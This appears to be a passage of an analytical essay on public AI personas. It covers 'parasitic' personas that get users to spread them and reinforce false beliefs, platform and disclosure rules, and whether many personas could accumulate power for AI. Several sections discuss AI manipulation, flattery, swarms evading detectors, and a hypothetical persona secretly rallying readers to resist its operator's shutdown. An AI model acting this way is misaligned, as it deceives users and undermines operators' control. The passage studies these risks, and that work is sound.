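Lopez argues that the personas persuade users to promote the personas' interests, and that this becomes parasitism when it harms the user, most often by reinforcing false beliefs. Lopez thinks the pattern probably arose without malicious intent.

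When a reader asked how common this was, Lopez reported 115 recorded cases and estimated a total between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Lopez had searched only about half of the Reddit communities on one list, and the count excludes people who never post about their persona. Lopez also searched for a recognisable style, so the cases look more alike than a random sample of attached users would.

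*The Rise of Parasitic AI* drew several objections from readers:

- One pointed out that the post mostly leaves out what the users believed. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a suffering mind has an ordinary reason to help it, and misguided kindness is not parasitism. Lopez replied that the AI had also encouraged users to feel important, and that a host's good intentions don't make a parasite harmless.
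- Another objected to the claim that most cases were "clearly" parasitic, which seemed to have no data behind it. The post now reads "seem parasitic in nature to me".
- Others argued that the model mostly reflects ideas the user brings to it. Lopez concedes that users often want to produce such a persona and then show it off.
- One reader traced the pattern back to earlier projects, including Truth Terminal and the Infinite Backrooms, which would mean that it didn't begin with GPT-4o.

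Nobody has compared these users' full conversation logs with those of other heavy users, which would help establish whether the AI or the person was usually the first to raise the idea of spreading the persona.

*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, argues that a pattern of ideas is what spreads, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could therefore express sincere goodwill while belonging to a pattern that harms people. The post predicts that different versions will specialise, with some maintaining long private relationships and others encouraging users to post widely. According to the post, it would be evidence against strong selection if the personas still looked much alike in late 2026.

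These cases also offer some evidence on whether devoted users can keep a character going after a company removes its model. Lopez reports that the vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o, and that activity fell noticeably in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew it. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology*, apparently Lopez, rechecked the original cases in December and found about half still active. Another commenter argued that new cases had largely stopped appearing once GPT-4o was gone, which suggests that the behaviour depended on that model and doesn't transfer easily to others.

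The December figure can't settle this, because paying users still had GPT-4o then. Some people may also have lost interest for other reasons, such as the novelty wearing off. The spores show that users can preserve a character's instructions and memories without the company's help, but users can't preserve the way a particular model would have answered. For people who missed GPT-4o's warmth, those responses may have been most of the character.

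### What platforms can enforce

A platform has more power over a public persona than the persona's followers do, but most platforms don't ban personas just for being AI. Their rules apply to automation, misleading media or spam, and a persona may fall under all three or none.

X allows automated accounts and offers a label that links a bot to the account of the person who manages it. Its developer rules require bots that use its programming interface to identify themselves and whoever is responsible for them. An openly AI persona like Truth Terminal can comply easily. A software-run persona that hides this breaks the rule, but X has to detect the automation before it can enforce the rule. The rule doesn't apply to a person who copies text from a chatbot and posts it by hand, because that account isn't automated.

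Meta's and YouTube's media rules mainly cover realistic pictures, video and sound. Meta requires a label on photorealistic video and realistic audio that AI has made or altered, and it adds labels itself when it detects signs of AI in a file. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic scenes, but not obvious animation or AI help with a script. A photorealistic monk like Yang Mun would probably need a label on YouTube, while Neuro-sama's cartoon appearance wouldn't require one. Neither company's media rules cover an undisclosed AI persona that posts only text, or a person who publishes an AI's words under their own name.

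Reddit bans spam and vote manipulation across the site, but largely lets each community's moderators decide whether to allow AI text. The community in the Zurich experiment banned AI-generated comments, whether they came from an openly AI persona, a hidden one or a human. The experiment showed that this rule is hard to enforce.

When a platform suspends an account, the account's followers have no formal say. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons and a way to appeal to the account holder, who for an AI persona is the operator. If the operator has lost interest, even a large and devoted audience has nobody to make the appeal.

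### What disclosure law covers

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide AI systems meant to talk directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that they did. The Act also requires disclosure of AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

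These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, a package of amendments passed that year, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not the duty to inform people. It also gave AI generators already on the market extra time to add machine-readable marks.

A persona's duties under the Act depend heavily on what it does. If Fern answers readers' questions, they have to know that they are talking to an AI. If it only publishes planting tips, the duty about direct conversation may not apply, and the rule on AI-written text is unlikely to apply because it covers only matters of public interest. It is unclear whether an invented face counts as a deepfake, because the Act defines one as content that resembles existing people, places or events. A person who posts AI-written political commentary is exempt from the text rule if they review the commentary and take responsibility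 for it. A persona that is openly an AI already meets most of these duties.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot avoids liability. The law counts an account as a bot if a person produces none, or almost none, of its posts or actions.

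The law would apply to a secretly automated Fern that recommended seeds for commission. It probably wouldn't cover Emily Hart, even though that persona sold subscriptions under a false identity, because Sam chose and published the posts himself. It also wouldn't cover MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, which wasn't meant to sell anything or win votes. Other laws, such as those on fraud or defamation, might still apply in both cases.

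### Proving that a person holds the account

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that websites let people prove they are human without giving their names, rather than ask AI accounts to identify themselves.

An issuer, such as a government, gives someone a digital credential after checking that they are a real person who hasn't already received one from it. This check could happen in person, because AI systems can't yet pass for people offline. When they join a website, a cryptographic proof shows that they hold a valid credential but not which one. The site gets a pseudonym that works only there, so two sites can't track the same person by comparing records.

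If each person gets one pseudonym per site, a banned operator can't use the same credential to return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier has much the same effect. The one-pseudonym limit would also stop one person from running a hundred supposedly human accounts, unless she could borrow or buy other people's credentials, or get several from different issuers.

The credential can't show who writes the posts. An operator could use her own to open an account and then let a model write everything. But an openly AI persona can't qualify by itself on a site that accepts only accounts with credentials. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use their credentials to vouch for AI agents acting on their behalf, which would let a site admit such a persona with a human sponsor.

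| Rule | Openly AI persona | Hidden AI persona | Human who posts AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's automation rules | Allowed if it identifies itself and its operator | Caught if X detects the automation | Not caught |
| Meta's and YouTube's media labels | Must label realistic media | Caught only for realistic media | Not caught |
| Reddit's community rules | Depends on the community | Depends on the community and on detection | Depends on the community and on detection |
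| Article 50 of the AI Act | Meets most duties | Caught if it converses with people, and for some published content | Usually exempt after review, if someone takes responsibility |
| California's bot law | Allowed if the disclosure is clear | Caught if automated and seeking sales or votes | Not caught |
| Personhood credentials | Needs a human sponsor or a separate type of account | Limits the number of accounts, but lets one through | Not caught |

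## Could the influence of many personas add up to power for AI systems?

The personas described so far depended on their operators for money and log-ins. But one model can write for thousands of personas, and their small effects might add up even if no single persona has much influence. The argument has five steps.

1. An audience and a good reputation help with many different goals, including o1's charity fundraiser in the AI Village.
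2. Because influence is useful, agents may have a slight tendency to gain it and avoid losing it. Direct evidence is thin, since most agents that looked for an audience had instructions to do so.
3. Lasting accounts let the gains accumulate. Platforms do keep an agent's followers and karma between sessions, although suspensions and fading interest often wipe them out.
4. Many personas run on a few models, so their tendencies may point the same way. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) lists Claude, GPT and Gemini as examples of the models behind Moltbook's agents, but the evidence for a common direction is mixed.
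5. The total could therefore matter even though no single persona does. This depends mainly on arithmetic, and on how readers respond to many personas at once.

### Is influence useful for almost any goal?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate goals, such as getting money or staying alive, help with a very wide range of final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines whether power is one of them. Tarsney defines power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of those outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He then imagines an agent whose goals are completely unknown, so it is as likely to prefer one outcome as any other. If one position offers everything another does and more, this agent will choose it more often than not.

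Suppose an agent can run Fern with or without an audience, and the only possible outcomes are that gardeners use more peat, use less, or change nothing. With an audience, the agent can bring about any of these, but without one, nothing changes. There is a two-thirds chance that the agent prefers one of the changes and so chooses the audience. Otherwise it prefers no change, which it can also get with an audience by staying silent, so it picks at random. It therefore chooses the audience five times out of six.

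That assumes an audience has no downside, but Truth Terminal's audience brought a hacker and a crowd of token promoters. If an audience has even a slight downside, an agent that wants nothing to change will refuse it, and the figure falls to two-thirds at most.

Tarsney proves a stronger result for anything that expands an agent's options in every direction, as money or computing power might. Almost any agent with goals would choose it, even at some small risk. Followers are less versatile. Five thousand gardeners can help Fern change what people plant, but they would be little help to an agent that wants to prove a theorem.

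Most real choices also involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants protection from the few bad ones, so it might prefer 200 loyal readers who would help it recover from a suspension. An agent that finds most outcomes disappointing wants a better chance of the few good ones, so it might prefer a million casual viewers. We therefore can't predict which audience an agent would try to build just from knowing that influence is useful.

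Tarsney concludes that the idea has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. It is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would satisfy almost any goal, than when many parties compete and seeking power is risky. Social media is much closer to the second case. Tarsney also does not claim that real AI systems have random goals. A persona's goals come from training and from its operator's instructions.

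### Would an agent pursue influence because it is useful?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) separates three claims that people often conflate: that power may help agents achieve their goals, that agents may therefore pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, Fern could gain followers by inventing celebrity scandals, but an agent that values accuracy would not do so.

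One result Thorstad criticises is a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that most ways of assigning rewards to an agent's possible states favour keeping options open. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so most reward assignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. The same theorem then implies that most reward assignments favour going to Dreamland.

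An operator could offer a persona an enormous private diary in exchange for its public account. The persona might recognise that the diary's pages are all much alike, in which case counting its options is a poor way to predict what it will do. If it doesn't recognise this, the operator has an easy way to make it give up its followers.

Thorstad mainly objects that the theorems don't support the claim about permanent loss of control. The argument about many personas is meant to avoid this problem by replacing one agent's strong desire for power with thousands of weak tendencies. But even the claim that agents have a weak tendency needs evidence, and Thorstad's complaint that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers still applies, because operators and AI companies choose what to reward. An operator who earns commission has an obvious reason to tell her agent to find more readers,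 so instructions are a more likely source of follower-seeking than an agent's own reasoning about power.

In an essay from his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith sets out what would have to be true for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in ways its designers did not intend. It must act on plans, and it must care about consequences far enough ahead to get the power and use it. The second condition is hard to meet when the power would come from an audience, which usually takes months to build. An agent that starts a session, writes a post and stops has no reason to build a following unless its instructions or memory files give it a longer-term goal.

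Going rogue must also look better to the agent than behaving. Carlsmith considers how satisfied the agent is with behaving, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

Suppose Fern's operator plans to close the account, and the agent could secretly ask readers to protest. If this worked, the agent could post about tomatoes for a few more months, though the operator could still cut that short. The agent would have to deceive her, and if the attempt failed, she might rewrite its instructions. Unless the agent cares a great deal about the account, it has little reason to try.

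Small steps toward influence pass Carlsmith's test more easily. For example, ending each post with a question keeps readers coming back, needs no deception and carries almost no risk. This kind of influence-seeking is the most plausible, but it is also the least rogue, because the operator would probably approve of it.

A shared tendency to seek followers can also make personas rivals. If 10,000 agents each try to build a bigger audience for their own accounts, they compete for the same readers. Their gains add up to greater combined influence only if they also push those readers toward the same views or actions.

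### Adding up 10,000 small effects

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10,000 personas have 1,000 readers each, and each persona shifts the combined opinion of its readers on some question by a small amount, ε. If the personas lean in random directions, most of their effects cancel out, and the typical total is √10,000 × ε, or 100ε. If they all lean the same way, the total is 10,000ε, a hundred times as much. If only a slight majority leans one way, with 5,500 on one side and 4,500 on the other, the total is still 1,000ε.

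Adding more personas can increase the number of people influenced without influencing any of them more. Suppose each persona shifts its readers' opinions by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, and nobody reads more than one persona. If the personas reach ten million people in total, each person still shifts by only 0.1 points. This might decide an extremely close referendum, but it would not change many minds.

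The total shrinks if some operators instruct their personas to push the other way. Overlapping audiences also shrink it, because the tenth persona to make a point usually persuades a reader less than the first did. The table assumes that each reader follows ten personas from the same side, which leaves only a million readers, and that ten personas together move a reader √10 (about 3.2) times as far as one would. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

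| Added assumption | Total effect |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 personas lean the same way | 10,000ε |
| Operators make 3,000 of them push equally hard the other way | 4,000ε |
| Each reader follows ten personas, with diminishing effect | about 1,265ε |
| Only one reader in ten still looks at the posts | about 126ε |

The final figure is a little over 1% of the first. Inactive readers and overlapping audiences would also weaken personas that lean in random directions, so personas that all lean the same way would still have more effect.

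Conversation between readers could push the personas' total influence back up. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models a social network in which an AI system alters the opinions that users express and see. It shows that the network can amplify the AI's bias and shift collective opinion in the same direction. But the model places a single AI system between all the users, so it assumes that the influence all pushes in one direction, which may not be true of separate personas.

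### Do personas on the same model lean the same way?

Carlsmith expects copies of one model to be highly correlated in whether they share human goals, and thinks some correlation probably persists between models trained in similar ways. To test this for public personas, researchers would need to know which model each persona uses, and on Moltbook they usually can't tell. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents there name a model in their profile, and 89% of those name Claude.

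The closest evidence from agents posting freely comes from Chirper.ai, a social network where every user is an AI agent with a memory. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed seven million posts by 32,000 agents. They classed 7,185 agents as leaning liberal and 943 as leaning conservative. The other three-quarters fell into neither group.

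This pattern fits a shared lean, but it has other possible causes. Most agents began with a "backstory", a description of their character, and the backstories may have leaned liberal too. Over time, agents also grew more similar to the accounts they were connected to, so some may have picked up opinions from others. The 4,805 agents without a backstory would be the best place to look for a lean that comes from the model. The posts date from April 2023 to May 2024, so they don't show how current models behave.

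In a more controlled comparison between models, *Physics of Agents* (2026) simulated communities of agents that discussed political statements over eight rounds, and recorded how many communities leaned right overall.

| Model | Right-leaning communities at the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53% | Slightly lower |

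Communities running on Gemma ended up almost entirely on one side, while most of those on GPT-4o-mini stayed on the other. On a platform with a mix of models, some of these leanings might therefore cancel out. The models were small and the discussions were structured, so personas that run on larger models and choose their own topics could behave differently.

Operators might also create variety by giving their personas different characters. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving eight models 1,144 character profiles with 26 attributes each. On 131 moral scenarios, a character's assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers. One small model, Qwen3-4B, gave the same rating for every character on 17 scenarios. Adding more characters did not solve the lack of variety. The eight models did not include Claude, GPT or Gemini.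 A questionnaire may also bring out less of a character than months of posting would.

*More Is Not More* (2026) found that, across seven models, giving the model a persona substantially widened the range of opinions it produced. Most of the gain came from the first, simplest description, while more detail added little and sometimes narrowed the range. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) likewise found that personas grew more alike as their descriptions became more detailed. These results suggest that operators can vary their personas' opinions with a few words, but that a detailed biography may not make the personas any more independent.

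A platform's communities can also look alike simply because the same agents post in many of them. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* found that this partly explained why Moltbook's communities looked more alike than Reddit's. Without those agents, Moltbook's communities may even have been more distinctive in their topics.

These studies measure politics, morals and personality, and none of them shows agents favouring more influence for AI. If thousands of personas nudged readers to the left because of their training, AI would be affecting society, but no AI system would necessarily have gained power in Tarsney's sense, which requires being able to choose the direction of that influence.

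### When a person chooses the direction

An operator can give many personas a shared goal. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a common objective and adapt to readers' reactions with little supervision. A single adversary could run thousands of these agents across several platforms. The agents could vary their tone and timing to avoid detectors that look for identical behaviour.

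Such a swarm could create a false consensus. If twenty gardeners who seem independent praise the same fertiliser, a reader may treat this as twenty separate pieces of evidence, even though one company wrote the instructions for all of them. Many personas could therefore be more persuasive than the diminishing effect in the earlier table implies.

Schroeder and colleagues distinguish existing trends from projections. Their example of a large operation before generative AI, Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, had limited reach. One percent of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI could remove the limits of human labour. But producing text with less labour doesn't by itself widen the audience, as the 2026 AI Village fundraiser showed.

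*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) separates swarms, which have some autonomy, from coordinated personas that human operators still largely direct. Any power that the directed personas gain clearly belongs to their operators. Who holds the power could be less clear with a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agents might develop their own norms and abandon the constraints their designers gave them. An operator would then have built the shared audience but lost control of what the agents did with it. This is a projection, and they report no actual case.

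### Influence that shifts without a plan

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system seeks power. Its section on culture treats ideas and habits as competing variants that spread when people adopt them. The spread of harmful variants has been limited because a community that they ruined could no longer pass them on. If AI systems increasingly create, spread and consume culture, this limit could weaken, and ideas that are easy for AI to reproduce could gain an advantage.

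Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and later models were trained on this material. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company. The researchers consider the actual harm small. People did much of the spreading, as they did with the Spiral Personas, without anyone having to plan the result.

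The same process could affect public personas even if none of them wanted followers. Operators copy accounts that do well and close those that don't. Suppose 1% of personas have a habit, such as flattering readers, that makes these personas multiply 10% faster each month than the rest. After four years, about half of all personas would have the habit. They would seem to be trying to keep their audiences, although operators had just kept the personas that readers liked.

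For now, human choices limit this kind of selection, because people read most public personas and pay to run them. The limit is weaker on Moltbook, where agents make up most of the audience, but people still pay for those agents. The danger Kulveit and colleagues describe would grow if agents could earn money from other agents and cover their own running costs, which the OpenLife agents failed to do.

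Their broader argument is theoretical, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like theirs for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A persona's growth can be interrupted, for instance by a suspension. But suspending one flattering persona doesn't stop operators from copying its flattery elsewhere.

### Who would hold the power?

Operators' control of money and passwords is a good reason to doubt that personas are accumulating resources of their own. It is a weaker reason to doubt that personas influence opinions independently of their operators. If a model's training gives all its personas a slight lean, their operators may not know about it and may gain nothing from it.

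The company that makes the model is better placed to use such a lean, because it can change the behaviour of thousands of personas with one update. Tsirtsis and colleagues found evidence that Grok's "Explain this post" feature on X had a pro-life bias on abortion-related content, and traced it to specific design choices. Grok was not acting as a separate persona there, but the example shows how a developer's decisions can affect what many people read. If many small effects did add up, the developer would be more likely than the model to hold the resulting power.

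Scarce attention is another reason to doubt that the influence of many personas would add up to power. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found that nearly 40% of the Moltbook agents that wrote discussion posts wrote only one, while the top 1% wrote 31.7% of them. The number of accounts is therefore much higher than the number of personas that could influence anyone.

But concentrated attention also makes random leanings less likely to cancel out. If 10,000 equally popular personas lean at random, their typical combined effect is 1% of what it would be if they all agreed. If 100 personas share the same total attention, the typical effect is 10%. A few very popular personas on one model could therefore matter more than a huge number of obscure ones.

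The agents in these cases also mostly pursued goals that people had given them. The AI Village agents sought an audience for their fundraiser, and MJ Rathbun blogged because it was told to. The OpenLife agents are a partial exception, but the researchers changed the agents' instructions, which may explain some of what the agents did.

Agents may seek influence as a way of doing what someone asked, as o1 did on Reddit, so the first two steps of the argument could still hold when an agent's goal is assigned. But we can't tell from these cases of assigned goals whether agents would want an audience for other reasons.

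Researchers could test whether AI agents tend to hold on to influence by giving them a task for which followers are useless, such as correcting a private plant database, along with a social media account that already has followers. They could then offer the agents a slightly faster way to finish, which requires deleting the account. An agent that cares only about the task should delete it. If agents on several models kept their accounts despite the delay, and did so less often when the accounts had no followers, this would be direct evidence of the tendency.
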